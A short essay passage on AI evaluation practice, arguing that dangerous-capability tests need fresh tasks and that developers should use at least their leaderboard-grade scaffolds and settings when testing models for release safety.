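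Reviewers and evaluators can require different levels of evidence without disagreeing about the facts. A gain from luck or leaked answers is not real in either setting, so evaluators also need fresh tasks, or they will report dangers that don't exist. They can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a conference would want, because missing a dangerous ability may do far more harm than testing for one that turns out to be absent. That risk justifies caution about an uncertain result, but it doesn't justify treating a discredited result as sound.

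Companies can also be inconsistent in ways that benefit them. A developer might use its best scaffold for the scores in an announcement and a plain one for its safety tests, or credit the model when a result is impressive and the scaffold when the same result looks dangerous. OpenAI has complained that discarding a model's reasoning makes its ARC-AGI-3 score misleadingly low. If so, the same could happen to scores on hacking or biology tests. A developer that considers certain settings necessary for a fair leaderboard should use at least those settings when it tests whether the model is safe to release.
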